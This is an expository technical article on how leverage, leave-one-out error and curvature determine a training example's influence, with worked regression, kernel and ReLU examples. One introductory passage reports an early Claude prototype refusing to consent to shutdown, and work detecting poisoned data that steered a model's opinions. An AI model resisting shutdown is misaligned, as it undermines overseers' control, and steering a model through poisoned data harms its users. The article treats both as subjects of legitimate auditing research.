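# How Curvature and Neighbouring Data Determine the Influence of a Single Training Example

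## What it means for one training example to influence a model

The influence of a training example is the change in a trained model, or in one of its predictions, that results from removing the example from the training data or changing its weight. Many examples in a large dataset have very little influence, and a few have a great deal. The usual explanation is that influence depends on how well the remaining data predict the example and how sharply the learned function bends near it.

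A model such as a neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Each training example z pairs an input, say a photograph, with a label, say "dog". A loss function L measures how far the model's output falls from the label, and training searches for the weights θ that make the total loss over all n examples as small as possible:

L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)

The training loss is a sum with one term for each example, and the final weights are a compromise among all the terms. Some authors divide the sum by n, the number of examples, which doesn't change the best weights. We can find the influence of one example by deleting its term, training again from scratch, and comparing the two models.

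The idea of influence comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied how a small change in the data moves an estimate. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) took a direct approach, deleting one point, refitting the regression, and measuring how far the coefficients moved.

Auditors of AI systems now use the same comparison, or estimates of it, to trace a model's behaviour back to its data. For example, the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* linked an early Claude prototype's refusal to consent to shutdown to texts that included a science-fiction passage about the computer HAL and a story of a man trying to survive in a desert. The comparison also helps with repairing models, since *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) was able to identify poisoned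 examples that steered a language model's opinions. However, the reason an example is influential often remains unclear. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to select fine-tuning data that raised or lowered a model's rate of misaligned answers, but did not convincingly explain why those examples were influential.

### Retraining without one example

Write θ₋ᵢ for the weights that training produces without example zᵢ. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out influence of zᵢ on the prediction for some other example z as

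L(z, θ₋ᵢ) − L(z, θ)

A positive value means that the model does better on z when its training data include zᵢ, and a negative value means that it does worse.

This definition is simple and applies to any kind of model, but computing it for every example in a dataset of n examples takes n + 1 training runs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is infeasible for large language models, so most work at that scale relies on influence functions, which are formulas that estimate the effect without retraining.

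Randomness in training also makes influence hard to measure. A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. According to Panda and colleagues, the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examined this with a small network on a standard regression dataset. Across repeated runs, the models' outputs overlapped almost completely whichever single example was left out, and the effects of individual examples became visible only in averages over a very large number of runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that one example needs on the order of 1/σ² runs, where σ is the acceptable standard deviation of the estimate, so halving σ takes four times as many runs. For neural networks it therefore seems best to interpret "influence"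 as an average difference over many runs, because the difference between a single pair of models can have nothing to do with the missing example.

### Weights, predictions and the whole function

The phrase "the model changes" can mean several things, and a training example can have a large effect in one sense and a small one in another.

One option is to measure the change in the weights. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) uses n times the squared distance between the weights with and without the example. This is informative in a linear model because each weight has a fixed role, but it can mislead in a neural network, where swapping two hidden units along with their connections moves the weights a long way without changing any output.

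Self-influence is the effect of a training example on the model's prediction for that same example. It is usually the easiest effect to find, since training on an example directly lowers its loss. An auditor more often cares about the effect on other predictions, such as whether one mislabelled X-ray changes the diagnosis for a new patient. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, call this cross-influence.

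Finally, a training example can affect the whole function, meaning the model's outputs over all the inputs it might receive. In practice, researchers approximate this effect with a test set, and most methods add up the influences on the individual test examples. Positive and negative influences cancel in this sum, so a training example that improves half of the predictions and worsens the other half by the same amount has a total influence of zero, even though the function has changed a good deal.

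### Leave-one-out prediction and error

The leave-one-out prediction for an example is the prediction from a model trained on all the other examples. The leave-one-out error is the difference between that prediction and the example's label.

The simplest possible model outputs the same number for every input. With squared error as the loss, training sets this number to the average of the labels. For the labels 2, 4 and 9, the model outputs 5. Without the 9 it outputs 3, so the leave-one-out error of the 9 is 6, and restoring the 9 moves the output by 2. Without the 4 it outputs 5.5, so the leave-one-out error of the 4 is 1.5 in size, and restoring the 4 moves the output by 0.5. In both cases, restoring the example moves the output a third of the way to its label.

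This differs from the training error, the gap that remains after the model has trained on the example. The 9 has a training error of 4 because it has already raised the average. Ranking examples by training error can therefore miss the influential ones, even after correcting for the expected size of each error. In employment figures for 1947 to 1962, Cook found that 1956 had the largest error relative to its standard error, yet deleting 1951 moved the regression coefficients much further than deleting 1956 did. Training error is even less useful for deep networks, which can reach almost zero loss on every training example, including those with random labels.

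An example is "predictable from its neighbours" if its leave-one-out error is small, and those neighbours need not be close to it. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) illustrate this with a straight line of slope 1.96 fitted to a cloud of points. Adding a point far outside the cloud, but in line with it, changes the slope to 2.00. Adding a point whose coordinates are each ordinary, but which breaks the pattern, changes the slope to 1.69. The distant point has no near neighbours, but it can still be predicted from the rest of the data because the fitted line extends beyond the cloud.

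For models that rely on nearby examples, which examples are nearby depends on how the data is represented. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles may share almost no pixel values and still produce nearly the same features, the internal quantities from which a network computes its answer. Conversely, adding a short stroke to a handwritten digit changes few pixels but can turn it into another digit. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method that takes features from a pretrained network and computes exact leave-one-out influence for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the closest training examples. Across several tasks, its rankings resembled those from actual retraining, which is some evidence that closeness in features is the kind that matters for influence. The choice of representation matters less for a fixed feature extractor than for a network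 that learns its features from the same data, where removing an example can also change which examples are neighbours.

### Three quantities called curvature

Curvature is a second derivative, which measures how fast a slope changes. The literature on influence uses the word for three different second derivatives, and they do not all have the same implications for an example's influence.

Function curvature is the second derivative of a function with respect to its input. The function may be the true one behind the data or the one the model has learned. If its graph is straight between two points, a line drawn through them also passes through a third point in the middle, but if the graph bends, the line misses that point. High function curvature therefore goes with high influence, because the middle point is hard to predict from the points on either side.

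Input-loss curvature measures how sharply the loss on one example curves as its input changes, with the trained weights held fixed. Slightly changing the pixels of a typical training photograph leaves the loss low, but if the model has fitted the photograph in isolation, the loss may rise steeply in many directions. Examples with high curvature tend to have high self-influence.

Weight-space curvature describes how the loss, usually averaged over the training set, changes with the weights. Imagine a ball at the bottom of a long valley with steep sides. The same push moves the ball far along the valley floor but hardly at all up the sides. A training example pushes the weights in this way through the gradient of its loss. For a broad class of linear models, Cui shows that the resulting change in the weights is approximately that gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix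 of all second derivatives of the loss, and divided by n. The inverse is largest in the flattest directions, so high weight-space curvature goes with low influence.

A statement such as "influential examples lie in regions of high curvature" can therefore be true or false, depending on which second derivative the writer means.

### The argument in five premises

1. **An example that the rest of the data predict adds little.** Suppose a model trained without the example already has the lowest possible loss on it. Restoring the example adds one term to the sum, and the current weights already minimise both the old sum and the new term, so they minimise the total and nothing needs to move. This holds exactly when the loss can reach its minimum and only one set of weights is best. The usual loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero, so even a well-predicted example keeps a slight effect.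 The converse of the premise is false. In a simple regression, a point at the average input value can have any label whatsoever without altering the slope.

*On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli, 2023) distinguishes points to memorise from points to generalise upon. It describes points to memorise as isolated, typically causing large changes in the weights and in the surface that divides the classes. Points to generalise upon belong to dense clusters and change both only modestly. The formal definition, however, sorts points by the size of the estimated weight change and does not mention density. The paper therefore assumes the connection between isolation and influence, and the distant point on the regression line is an exception to it.

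2. **Neighbours predict badly where the function bends.** For the function x², the values at 1 and 3 are 1 and 9. Their average is 5, while the true value at 2 is 4. For the straight function 2x the same procedure gives exactly the right answer. How much a bend matters also depends on how far apart the neighbours are, since a dense enough sample makes almost any smooth curve look straight. Nor is a bend the only source of error: a wrong label in a perfectly flat region produces a large leave-one-out error too.

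3. **Classifiers bend most near class boundaries.** The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Far from it, the predicted probability of a class sits close to 0 or 1 and barely changes. Across the boundary it climbs from one level to the other, and a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again has to bend twice. For the standard logistic curve the bending is strongest where the probability is about 21% and 79%. At the boundary itself, where the curve is steepest, the second derivative is zero. "Near" is therefore the right word in this premise, and "at" would be wrong.

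4. **So a minority of examples shapes the boundary.** Cui derives a result of this kind for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, with the number of examples comparable to the number of input dimensions. Most examples have low to moderate influence on the weights, with a thin tail of higher values, and average influence falls with distance from the boundary. The average hides a split. At a given distance, most examples have little influence and a smaller group has much more, and the high values occur among examples that the model misclassifies. The derivation runs through the loss gradient and the Hessian and makes no use of how the function bends between neighbours. It supports this conclusion without testing the two premises before it.

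5. **Deep networks fit the unpredictable examples by memorising them.** If a network reaches almost zero loss on an example, and a network trained without that example has a high loss there, then the example's own presence accounts for the difference. Its self-influence is nearly equal to its leave-one-out loss. Researchers express this as a memorisation score, the gain in the probability of a correct answer that comes from including the example. That networks are able to fit such examples is well established, since they can fit entirely random labels.

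The effect on other predictions is much less certain. Usynin and colleagues note that examples with high self-influence include both mislabelled or low-quality ones, which help with nothing else, and rare but genuine ones, which a model needs in order to handle similar cases later. The two kinds are statistically indistinguishable during training.

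## The exact rule for linear and kernel models: leave-one-out error times leverage

An example that the other data predict perfectly has no influence, and a short proof shows this for every kind of model. For linear regression and kernel models, the exact influence of any example is its leave-one-out error times its leverage. Leverage is the fraction of an example's leave-one-out error that training on the example removes.

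### When adding an example changes nothing

Write L₋ᵢ(θ) for the total loss on every example except i, and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. The weights θ₋ᵢ from training without example i minimise L₋ᵢ. If they also minimise ℓᵢ, then for any other weights θ,

L₋ᵢ(θ) ≥ L₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) and ℓᵢ(θ) ≥ ℓᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), so

L₋ᵢ(θ) + ℓᵢ(θ) ≥ L₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) + ℓᵢ(θ₋ᵢ).

No weights have a lower total loss than θ₋ᵢ, so adding the example need not change the weights. The proof assumes that training finds a true minimum, but it doesn't require the model to be linear or the loss to be smooth.

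The proof also doesn't specify which minimiser training returns when there are several. Suppose the model is a straight line and the only training point is (1, 1). Every line through that point has zero loss. If training returns y = x, adding the point (2, 2) changes nothing, because the line already passes through it. If training returns the flat line y = 1, adding (2, 2) changes the slope from 0 to 1. A similar ambiguity arises in large neural networks, since many settings of the weights fit the same data. In linear regression, a small penalty on the size of the weights removes the ambiguity. The penalty counts as one more term in L₋ᵢ, and only one set of weights then minimises the sum.

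Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Because this loss never quite reaches zero, each example keeps a small pull on the weights, proportional to the gap between that probability and 1. An example that the model already gets right with probability 0.999 pulls 500 times less on the model's output than one at 0.5. If the total loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction of weight space, the weights can move by no more than the length of the gradient of ℓᵢ at θ₋ᵢ, divided by μ. "Nothing" therefore becomes "little", as long as the loss has no very flat directions. (The loss that support vector machines use does reach its minimum, so many of their training examples have exactly zero influence.)

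### Least squares

Linear regression predicts xᵀβ, where x is a list of input values, including a constant 1 for the intercept, and β is the list of coefficients. Let A be the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over all examples except i, and b the sum of xⱼyⱼ over the same examples. The coefficients with the smallest squared error satisfy

Aβ₋ᵢ = b without example i, and

(A + xᵢxᵢᵀ)β = b + xᵢyᵢ with it.

Write eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ₋ᵢ for the leave-one-out error. Subtracting (A + xᵢxᵢᵀ)β₋ᵢ from both sides of the second equation leaves

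(A + xᵢxᵢᵀ)(β − β₋ᵢ) = xᵢeᵢ.

If eᵢ is zero, the coefficients don't change. Otherwise we need the inverse of A + xᵢxᵢᵀ, which differs from A by a matrix of rank one. The Sherman–Morrison formula for such inverses gives

(A + xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹xᵢ = A⁻¹xᵢ / (1 + uᵢ), where uᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ.

Multiplying by eᵢ gives the change in the coefficients, and multiplying again by xᵢᵀ gives the change in the prediction at the example itself:

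fitted value − leave-one-out prediction = hᵢ × eᵢ, with hᵢ = uᵢ / (1 + uᵢ).

The number hᵢ is the leverage. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, derives several of its properties from an equivalent definition, hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where the rows of X are all the training inputs. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the training set is p/n, the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples. It also equals the rate at which the fitted value at xᵢ rises with the label yᵢ. For a straight line, leverage is 1/n plus the squared distance of xᵢ from the average input as a fraction of the sum of these squared distances over the training set. A leverage of exactly 1 means that the other data leave some coefficient undetermined, for example because only one example has a nonzero value for some feature, so there is no unique leave-one-out prediction.

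For example, fit a straight line to five points with x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Let four labels lie on the line y = x and raise the remaining one by 5. The other four points predict its label from y = x, so its leave-one-out error is 5 wherever it sits. The effect on the fit, however, depends heavily on the position:

| Input of the raised point | Leverage | Rise of the fit at that input | Training error that remains | Slope of the new line |
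|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.82 | 3.18 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 3.61 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 3.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 4.68 | 0.32 | 1.54 |

The point at x = 10 pulls the line almost to its label, and because the line pivots, the fit at x = 0 falls by 0.73. The point at x = 3 raises the whole line by about 1 and barely tilts it. If either point lies on the line fitted to the others, its leave-one-out error is zero, so it has no influence, whatever its leverage.

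Leverage shrinks as the dataset grows. In a simulated regression that Ding uses, with 100 evenly spaced inputs, leverage is about 0.04 for the last point and 0.01 for the 50th. Adding 8 to a point's label therefore moves the fit at that point by about 0.3 for the last point and 0.08 for the 50th.

The training error is (1 − hᵢ)eᵢ, so the most influential point in the table has the smallest training error. Dividing each training error by 1 − hᵢ recovers the leave-one-out error, so a single fit gives all n leave-one-out errors.

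A large leave-one-out error doesn't prove that the example's own label is the odd one. When the label at x = 10 is raised, the point at x = 3 has a leave-one-out error of about 1.1 in magnitude, even though its own label is on the original line, because the four points used to predict it include the raised one.

Cook's distance, from the 1977 work on deleting single observations, combines leverage and leave-one-out error into one score. It adds up the squared changes in the predictions at all training inputs when observation i is deleted, then divides by the number of coefficients times the estimated noise variance. The sum alone equals hᵢeᵢ², which is about 23 for the raised point at x = 10 and about 5 at x = 3.

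Leverage doesn't depend on labels, so it can't identify bad labels by itself. In *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models*, McWilliams, Krummenacher and colleagues (2014) studied regressions in which random noise had corrupted the inputs of some examples. Because corrupted and clean examples had nearly the same leverage, the researchers sampled examples with probability inversely proportional to hᵢeᵢ² and fitted the regression to the sample. This reduced the bias and variance of the estimate. A version that needed less computation, using only the squared training error, also worked well in their experiments. The product rule would suggest this, because when all the leverages are similar, differences in influence come almost entirely from the errors.

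### Gaussian processes and kernel models

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at x and x′. The covariance is typically large for nearby inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The model makes predictions by conditioning this distribution on the training labels. Geostatisticians call the method kriging. Kernel ridge regression, which penalises rough functions instead of assigning probabilities, makes the same predictions when the penalty strength equals the assumed noise variance.

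Condition first on every example except i. At xᵢ the model now has a leave-one-out prediction and a remaining variance v, which measures how uncertain the other points leave the function's value there. Suppose the label yᵢ equals that value plus noise with variance s². Conditioning on yᵢ then moves the prediction at xᵢ by

v / (v + s²) × eᵢ,

and the prediction at any other input x by

c(x, xᵢ) / (v + s²) × eᵢ,

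where c(x, xᵢ) is the covariance between the function's values at x and xᵢ after accounting for the other examples. Chevalier and Ginsbourger (2012), in *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation*, prove the general form of this update, including the case of several new observations at once. Noise in the new label simply adds s² to the denominator.

The ratio v/(v + s²) is again the leverage. In linear regression with noise variance s², the other examples leave a variance of v = s²uᵢ at xᵢ, so the ratio becomes uᵢ/(1 + uᵢ), as before. The share of the error that the model closes therefore depends on how uncertain the function's value at xᵢ is, given the other data, relative to the noise in the label. The model moves most of the way to the label when this uncertainty is much larger than the noise, and hardly moves when it is much smaller.

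Neighbours reduce influence by predicting the label, which shrinks eᵢ, and by lowering v. Chevalier and Ginsbourger use an example that makes both effects easy to calculate. Their kernel is the smaller of the two inputs, which describes Brownian motion, a random path that starts at zero. Before any observations, the variance at the input 3/4 is also 3/4. An exact observation at 1/2 lowers it to 1/4, and a further one at 1 lowers it to 1/8. The prediction at 3/4 is then the average of the two neighbouring values. Suppose a new label arrives at 3/4 with a noise variance of 1/8. Its leverage would be 0.86 with no neighbours, 0.67 with only the neighbour at 1/2, and 0.50 with both. The two neighbours also confine its effect to inputs between 1/2 and 1. If the new label lies 1 above their average, the prediction rises by 0.5 at 3/4 and by 0.25 at 5/8 and 7/8.

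Smoother kernels don't cut off influence so sharply, but a few neighbours can still account for most of the reduction in v. Schaback (2024) studies the square root of v, which the kernel literature calls the power function, and treats it as a distance between a point and the set of its neighbours. Adding points never makes it larger. For random points in a square, about four well-chosen neighbours brought v at the centre close to its value with all the nearby points included. A corner needed about ten, and its v remained around four times higher. Points at the edge of a dataset therefore tend to have more leverage than points inside it, which matches the straight-line example. The best neighbours in the square were not always the nearest ones.

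The remaining variance v depends on the kernel and on where the other examples are, but not on the labels, so it doesn't show where the predictions are wrong. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (Ginsbourger and Schärer, 2021) demonstrates this with ten evenly spaced, noise-free observations of a function that has a large bump in the middle and is fairly flat on the right. The model's uncertainty was much the same across the whole range, but the leave-one-out errors varied. The largest was at the top of the bump, where the neighbours on both sides were lower. Errors were also large at the two ends, including the right end, where the full model's predictions were accurate. Removing an end point forces the model to extrapolate, so the leave-one-out error there can be high even if the function is easy to learn.

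As in linear regression, none of this requires retraining. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and let M = (K + s²I)⁻¹. The leave-one-out error of example i is the i-th entry of My divided by the i-th diagonal entry of M, and v + s² is 1 divided by that diagonal entry. Ginsbourger and Schärer trace the noise-free version to a 1983 paper by Dubrule.

These formulas hold the kernel and the noise variance fixed. In practice, people often estimate both from the same data, so even a perfectly predicted example can have influence by changing the estimates. This problem is more serious for neural networks that learn their own features.

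### A wrong label in a crowd and a right one far away

The rule gives clear answers in two cases where intuition might not.

Suppose twenty examples with almost identical inputs all have the label 0, the variance before any data is 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. This cluster reduces v to about 0.005. A new example in the same place, mislabelled as 1, has a leave-one-out error of 1, the largest possible if labels are 0 or 1. But its leverage is only 0.05, so the prediction moves from 0 to 0.05. Without the cluster, the same label would move the prediction from a default of 0 to 0.91.

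When s² is 0, the ratio v/(v + s²) equals 1 for any positive v, however small, so the model must pass through the wrong label. *An informational approach to the global optimization of expensive-to-evaluate functions* notes that kriging predictions no longer pass through the observations once the model assumes they are noisy. Without noise, close neighbours make the disturbance worse. Each kernel comes with a norm, a number that measures the size and roughness of a function, and the norm of the change that the new label causes is |eᵢ|/√v. Tightly packed neighbours make v small and the change large, because the function has to leave the neighbours' value and return to it within a very short distance. Neighbours therefore protect a model from a bad label only if the model assumes noise, and not if it must fit every label exactly.

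The noise level can differ between examples. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) found that variational learning, which trains a distribution over weights instead of a single setting, in effect assigns more label noise to atypical or ambiguous examples, such as an oddly written 6, than to ordinary ones. In the Gaussian-process formula, a higher s² would reduce the leverage an isolated example gets from its high v. This is only an analogy, because the result concerns classifiers.

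The opposite case is an outlier that the other data predict correctly. In the five-point example, put the point at x = 10 exactly on the line through the others. Its leverage is 0.94 and its error is zero, so the fitted line doesn't move, but the model becomes more certain. With labels of noise variance s², adding the point cuts the variance of the prediction at x = 10 from 14.7s² to 0.94s², and the standard error of the slope by a factor of about 3.5. In general, observing an example lowers the variance at x by c(x, xᵢ)²/(v + s²), which doesn't depend on the label. This outlier therefore scores zero on a measure of influence based only on predictions, even though it makes the line much harder for later data to move. A second point at x = 10, for instance, would have a leverage of 0.48 instead of 0.94.

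### Extending the product to other models

For most models, no exact formula exists. In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the product of error and uncertainty measures influence more generally, and whether it can do so during training, before the weights reach a minimum.

Their starting point is Bayesian. A posterior is the distribution over weights that remains plausible after seeing the data, and in simple models it is proportional to a starting distribution multiplied by one factor for each example. To remove an example, one divides by its factor. For a large family of distributions, including the normal, this division amounts to subtracting one list of numbers from another, and the result is exact. For other models, Nickl and colleagues treat each step of the training algorithm as an update to an approximate posterior of the same kind. Removing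 an example then becomes a subtraction at each step, and in the normal case it amounts to taking one optimiser step on that example in reverse. The resulting estimate for the model's output at example i is

output without i − output with i ≈ vᵢ × (prediction − label).

Here vᵢ is the variance of the output under the approximate posterior. It equals gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and H is the Hessian of the training loss. The substitute used for H depends on the optimiser. For plain stochastic gradient descent it is the identity matrix, so vᵢ reduces to the squared length of gᵢ.

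This product uses the training error instead of the leave-one-out error. In linear regression the product can still be exact if the variance is calculated without example i, because the training error is the leave-one-out error multiplied by 1 − hᵢ, and leaving out example i divides the variance by the same factor. The formula above includes example i in the variance, which takes less computation but is accurate only when leverage is low. In the table above, it estimates that removing the raised point changes the fit by 0.80 at x = 3, where the true change is 1.00, and by 0.30 at x = 10, where the true change is 4.68, so it would rank the two points in the wrong order. A network that has fitted an unusual example almost perfectly may pose a similar problem, because the example's training error is close to zero even though its true influence is large.

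Nickl and colleagues tested the estimates by removing individual examples from three datasets, retraining a different network for each dataset, and comparing the true changes in prediction with the estimated ones. The estimates roughly preserved the ranking of the examples. Most examples had extremely low influence on their own predictions. A small fraction accounted for most of the large values, and these were often images that looked mislabelled or ambiguous. The formula also estimates each leave-one-out loss, and the sum of these estimates can be used to forecast test loss. The forecast closely matched the actual test loss as the strength of the weight penalty varied. During training, the results depended more on the optimiser. An optimiser that builds up its own estimate of the posterior variance gave a good match, but adding a simple diagonal approximation of the Hessian to stochastic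 gradient descent worked very poorly.

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) applied the same product at a larger scale, using IVON, an optimiser that learns a variance for each weight during training. With a 26-million-parameter network and about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, the estimated leave-one-out loss closely followed the test loss throughout training. The corresponding estimate from AdamW, a standard optimiser, fell close to zero and followed the training loss instead. Among photographs of great white sharks, low-scoring ones were mostly typical and high-scoring ones were unusual. This pattern was judged by eye, so it is weaker evidence about individual influence than the earlier comparison with retraining.

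The Memory-Perturbation Equation omits a correction that Khan (2025) identifies in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*. The approximate posterior represents each remaining example by a simple stand-in for its loss, fitted around the current weights. Removing one example shifts the weights, so the other stand-ins should shift too, but the equation keeps them fixed. This causes no error for a linear model with squared loss, provided the approximation tracks the full covariance of the weights, because the stand-ins are then exact everywhere. It does cause error for a neural network, and Khan suggests either using a richer family of distributions or estimating the missing correction directly.

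*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by defining an example's influence on a quantity, such as a prediction, as the negative covariance between that quantity and the example's loss, taken over weights drawn from the posterior. In a Gaussian process with squared-error loss, this influence equals the training error at xᵢ times the posterior covariance between x and xᵢ, divided by s², which is again an error times an uncertainty. Because it measures the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight, it equals the true effect of removal multiplied by 1 − hᵢ, so it too underestimates the effect most for examples with high leverage.

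*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies a local version of this covariance at successive training checkpoints, using weights sampled near each one. It uses the correlation between the loss on a training example and the loss on a target to compare original training responses with rewritten ones. The sampled weights differ between checkpoints, so scores can be compared only within a checkpoint, and a higher score later in training doesn't show that an example has become more influential.

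## Function curvature: how far neighbours miss a point

The distance an example moves a model is the product of its leverage and its leave-one-out error. When the labels are accurate and the neighbours are close, large leave-one-out errors come mainly from function curvature, the bending of the function between those neighbours.

### Two neighbours and a bend

Take a smooth function f and three equally spaced inputs, x − h, x and x + h. Taylor expansion around x gives the two outer values:

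f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h f′(x) + ½h² f″(x)

f(x − h) ≈ f(x) − h f′(x) + ½h² f″(x)

The slope terms cancel in the average, so

f(x) − average of the neighbours ≈ −½h² f″(x).

For a straight line the gap is zero, however steep the line is. For f(x) = x² the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the gap is 0.01 in size when h = 0.1. At x = 1, for example, the neighbours' values are 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.01, while the true value is 1.

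Real data are rarely spaced so evenly. If the left neighbour is at distance a from x and the right one at distance b, the gap between f(x) and the line joining them is about −½ab f″(x). *Equidistribution-based training of Free Knot Splines and ReLU Neural Networks* (Appella, Arridge and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this formula. For x² with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the gap is 0.03 in size. If the two neighbours are fixed, the product ab is largest when x is halfway between them and falls to zero as x approaches either one, so one very close neighbour is enough to make the gap small.

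The formula needs a second derivative, which doesn't exist at a sharp corner. For the absolute value |x|, the neighbours of 0 both have the value h, so the gap is h in size and shrinks much more slowly than h² as the data get denser. For any three points, whether or not the function is smooth, the gap is exactly −ab/(a + b) times the change in slope from the line joining the left and middle points to the line joining the middle and right points.

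For a model that joins neighbouring points with straight lines, the leave-one-out error at a point is the gap between its label and the line joining its two neighbours. The model passes through every label, so each point's leverage is 1, and restoring the point moves the prediction there by the whole gap. The change shrinks to zero at the two neighbours, and predictions beyond them stay the same.

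### What a minimum-norm network does between points

A neural network can fit the same points without joining them by straight lines. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) works out exactly what the simplest networks may do instead. These networks have one input, one output and one layer of hidden units. Each unit applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit adds one kink to an otherwise straight graph. The network also has a linear term.

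With more hidden units than data points, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Hanin considers the fits with the smallest norm, which is the sum of squared weights on the hidden units. The norm excludes the linear term and the biases, which shift the kinks left or right.

Suppose a unit has input weight w and output weight v. It changes the slope of the graph by |wv| at its kink. Doubling w and halving v leaves the function as it was, so the same kink can have many different norms. The smallest occurs when w and v are equal in size, and half the sum of their squares is then |wv|. The lowest possible cost of a function is therefore the sum of the sizes of all its slope changes. Earlier researchers had established this, and Hanin turned it into rules for each interval between data points:

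1. Calculate the slope of the straight line from each point to the next.
2. At each interior point, subtract the slope on its left from the slope on its right. The sign of the result is the discrete curvature: positive if the data bend upwards there, negative if they bend downwards, and zero if the point is in line with its neighbours.
3. Draw straight lines through the first two points and through the last two, and extend them outwards.
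4. Draw straight lines on both sides of any point with zero curvature.
5. Draw a straight line between two neighbouring points whose curvatures have opposite signs.
6. Between two neighbouring points with positive curvature, the fit may bend. It must be convex, it can't rise above the straight line joining the two points, and it can't fall below the extensions of the lines on either side. If both curvatures are negative, the same rule applies upside down. In a longer run of points with the same sign, the fit has to remain convex (or concave) across the whole run.

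Step 6 leaves some freedom because a slope that rises from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the penalty whether it rises all at once or in stages. A slope that overshoots and comes back adds more, which rules out extra wiggles.

Here are the rules applied to seven points:

| Input | Label | Slope to the next point | Curvature | Fit up to the next point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none (end point) | straight |
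| 1 | 0 | 1 | positive | straight |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | zero | straight |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | positive | straight |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | negative | may bulge upwards |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | negative | straight |
| 6 | 3 | – | none (end point) | straight |

The fit can vary only between x = 4 and x = 5. It can stay flat at height 4, or continue upwards with slope 2 until x = 4.33, reach a height of 4.67 and come down with slope −1. It can also take any concave path between these two. The flat route changes the slope by 2 at one end and by 1 at the other, and the peaked route changes it by 3 at the peak, so the total change in slope is the same.

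If we predict each interior point from the straight line between its neighbours, the leave-one-out errors at inputs 1 to 5 are −0.5, 0, −0.5, 1 and 0.5. Each nonzero error has the opposite sign to the curvature at its point, as the exact formula implies.

### A redundant point can settle a tie

The label at x = 2 lies exactly on the line between its neighbours, so deleting the point doesn't change the join-the-dots fit. But it does remove the zero curvature that kept the minimum-norm fits straight from 1 to 3. The points at 1 and 3 are now neighbours, both with positive curvature, so step 6 applies. The fit can sag as far as the point where the flat line from the left meets the line of slope 2 from the right, which is at x = 2 and height 0. At x = 2, the minimum-norm networks all predict 1 when the point is included, but their predictions cover the whole range from 0 to 1 when it is deleted.

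Whether the point has any influence depends on how training chooses among the tied fits. One common choice is to include the biases in the norm being minimised. A kink at position p then adds a penalty of √(1 + p²) times its slope change, since a unit needs a larger bias to put its kink further from zero. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) uses this version and reports that it has a single best fit. In our example, two kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 3 have a total penalty of 4.58, while one kink of size 2 at x = 2 has a penalty of 4.47. Training therefore chooses the lowest of the tied fits, which predicts 0 at x = 2. Restoring the "redundant" point raises that prediction to 1.

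This is consistent with the earlier proof that a perfectly predicted example changes nothing. A straight line between the neighbours gives a label of 1 at x = 2, but the network trained without the point predicts 0, so its leave-one-out error is 1. For this network, a label of 0 at x = 2 would have no influence. A test for redundancy therefore has to use the model's own predictions, which can differ from linear interpolation.

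Other penalties break the tie in similar ways. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies a family of penalties that, for almost every one-dimensional dataset, select a unique fit with as few kinks as possible. In our example this is again the single-kink fit, with its kink at x = 2. For classification, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, found many minimum-norm solutions when the biases are not penalized and only one when they are. They also found that training with a weak weight penalty rules out most of the solutions in the first case. Within each interior run of inputs that share a label, the remaining solutions put all their kinks in one particular gap between consecutive inputs. Adding an example inside that gap would narrow the choice further, even if all the remaining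 solutions already classified it correctly.

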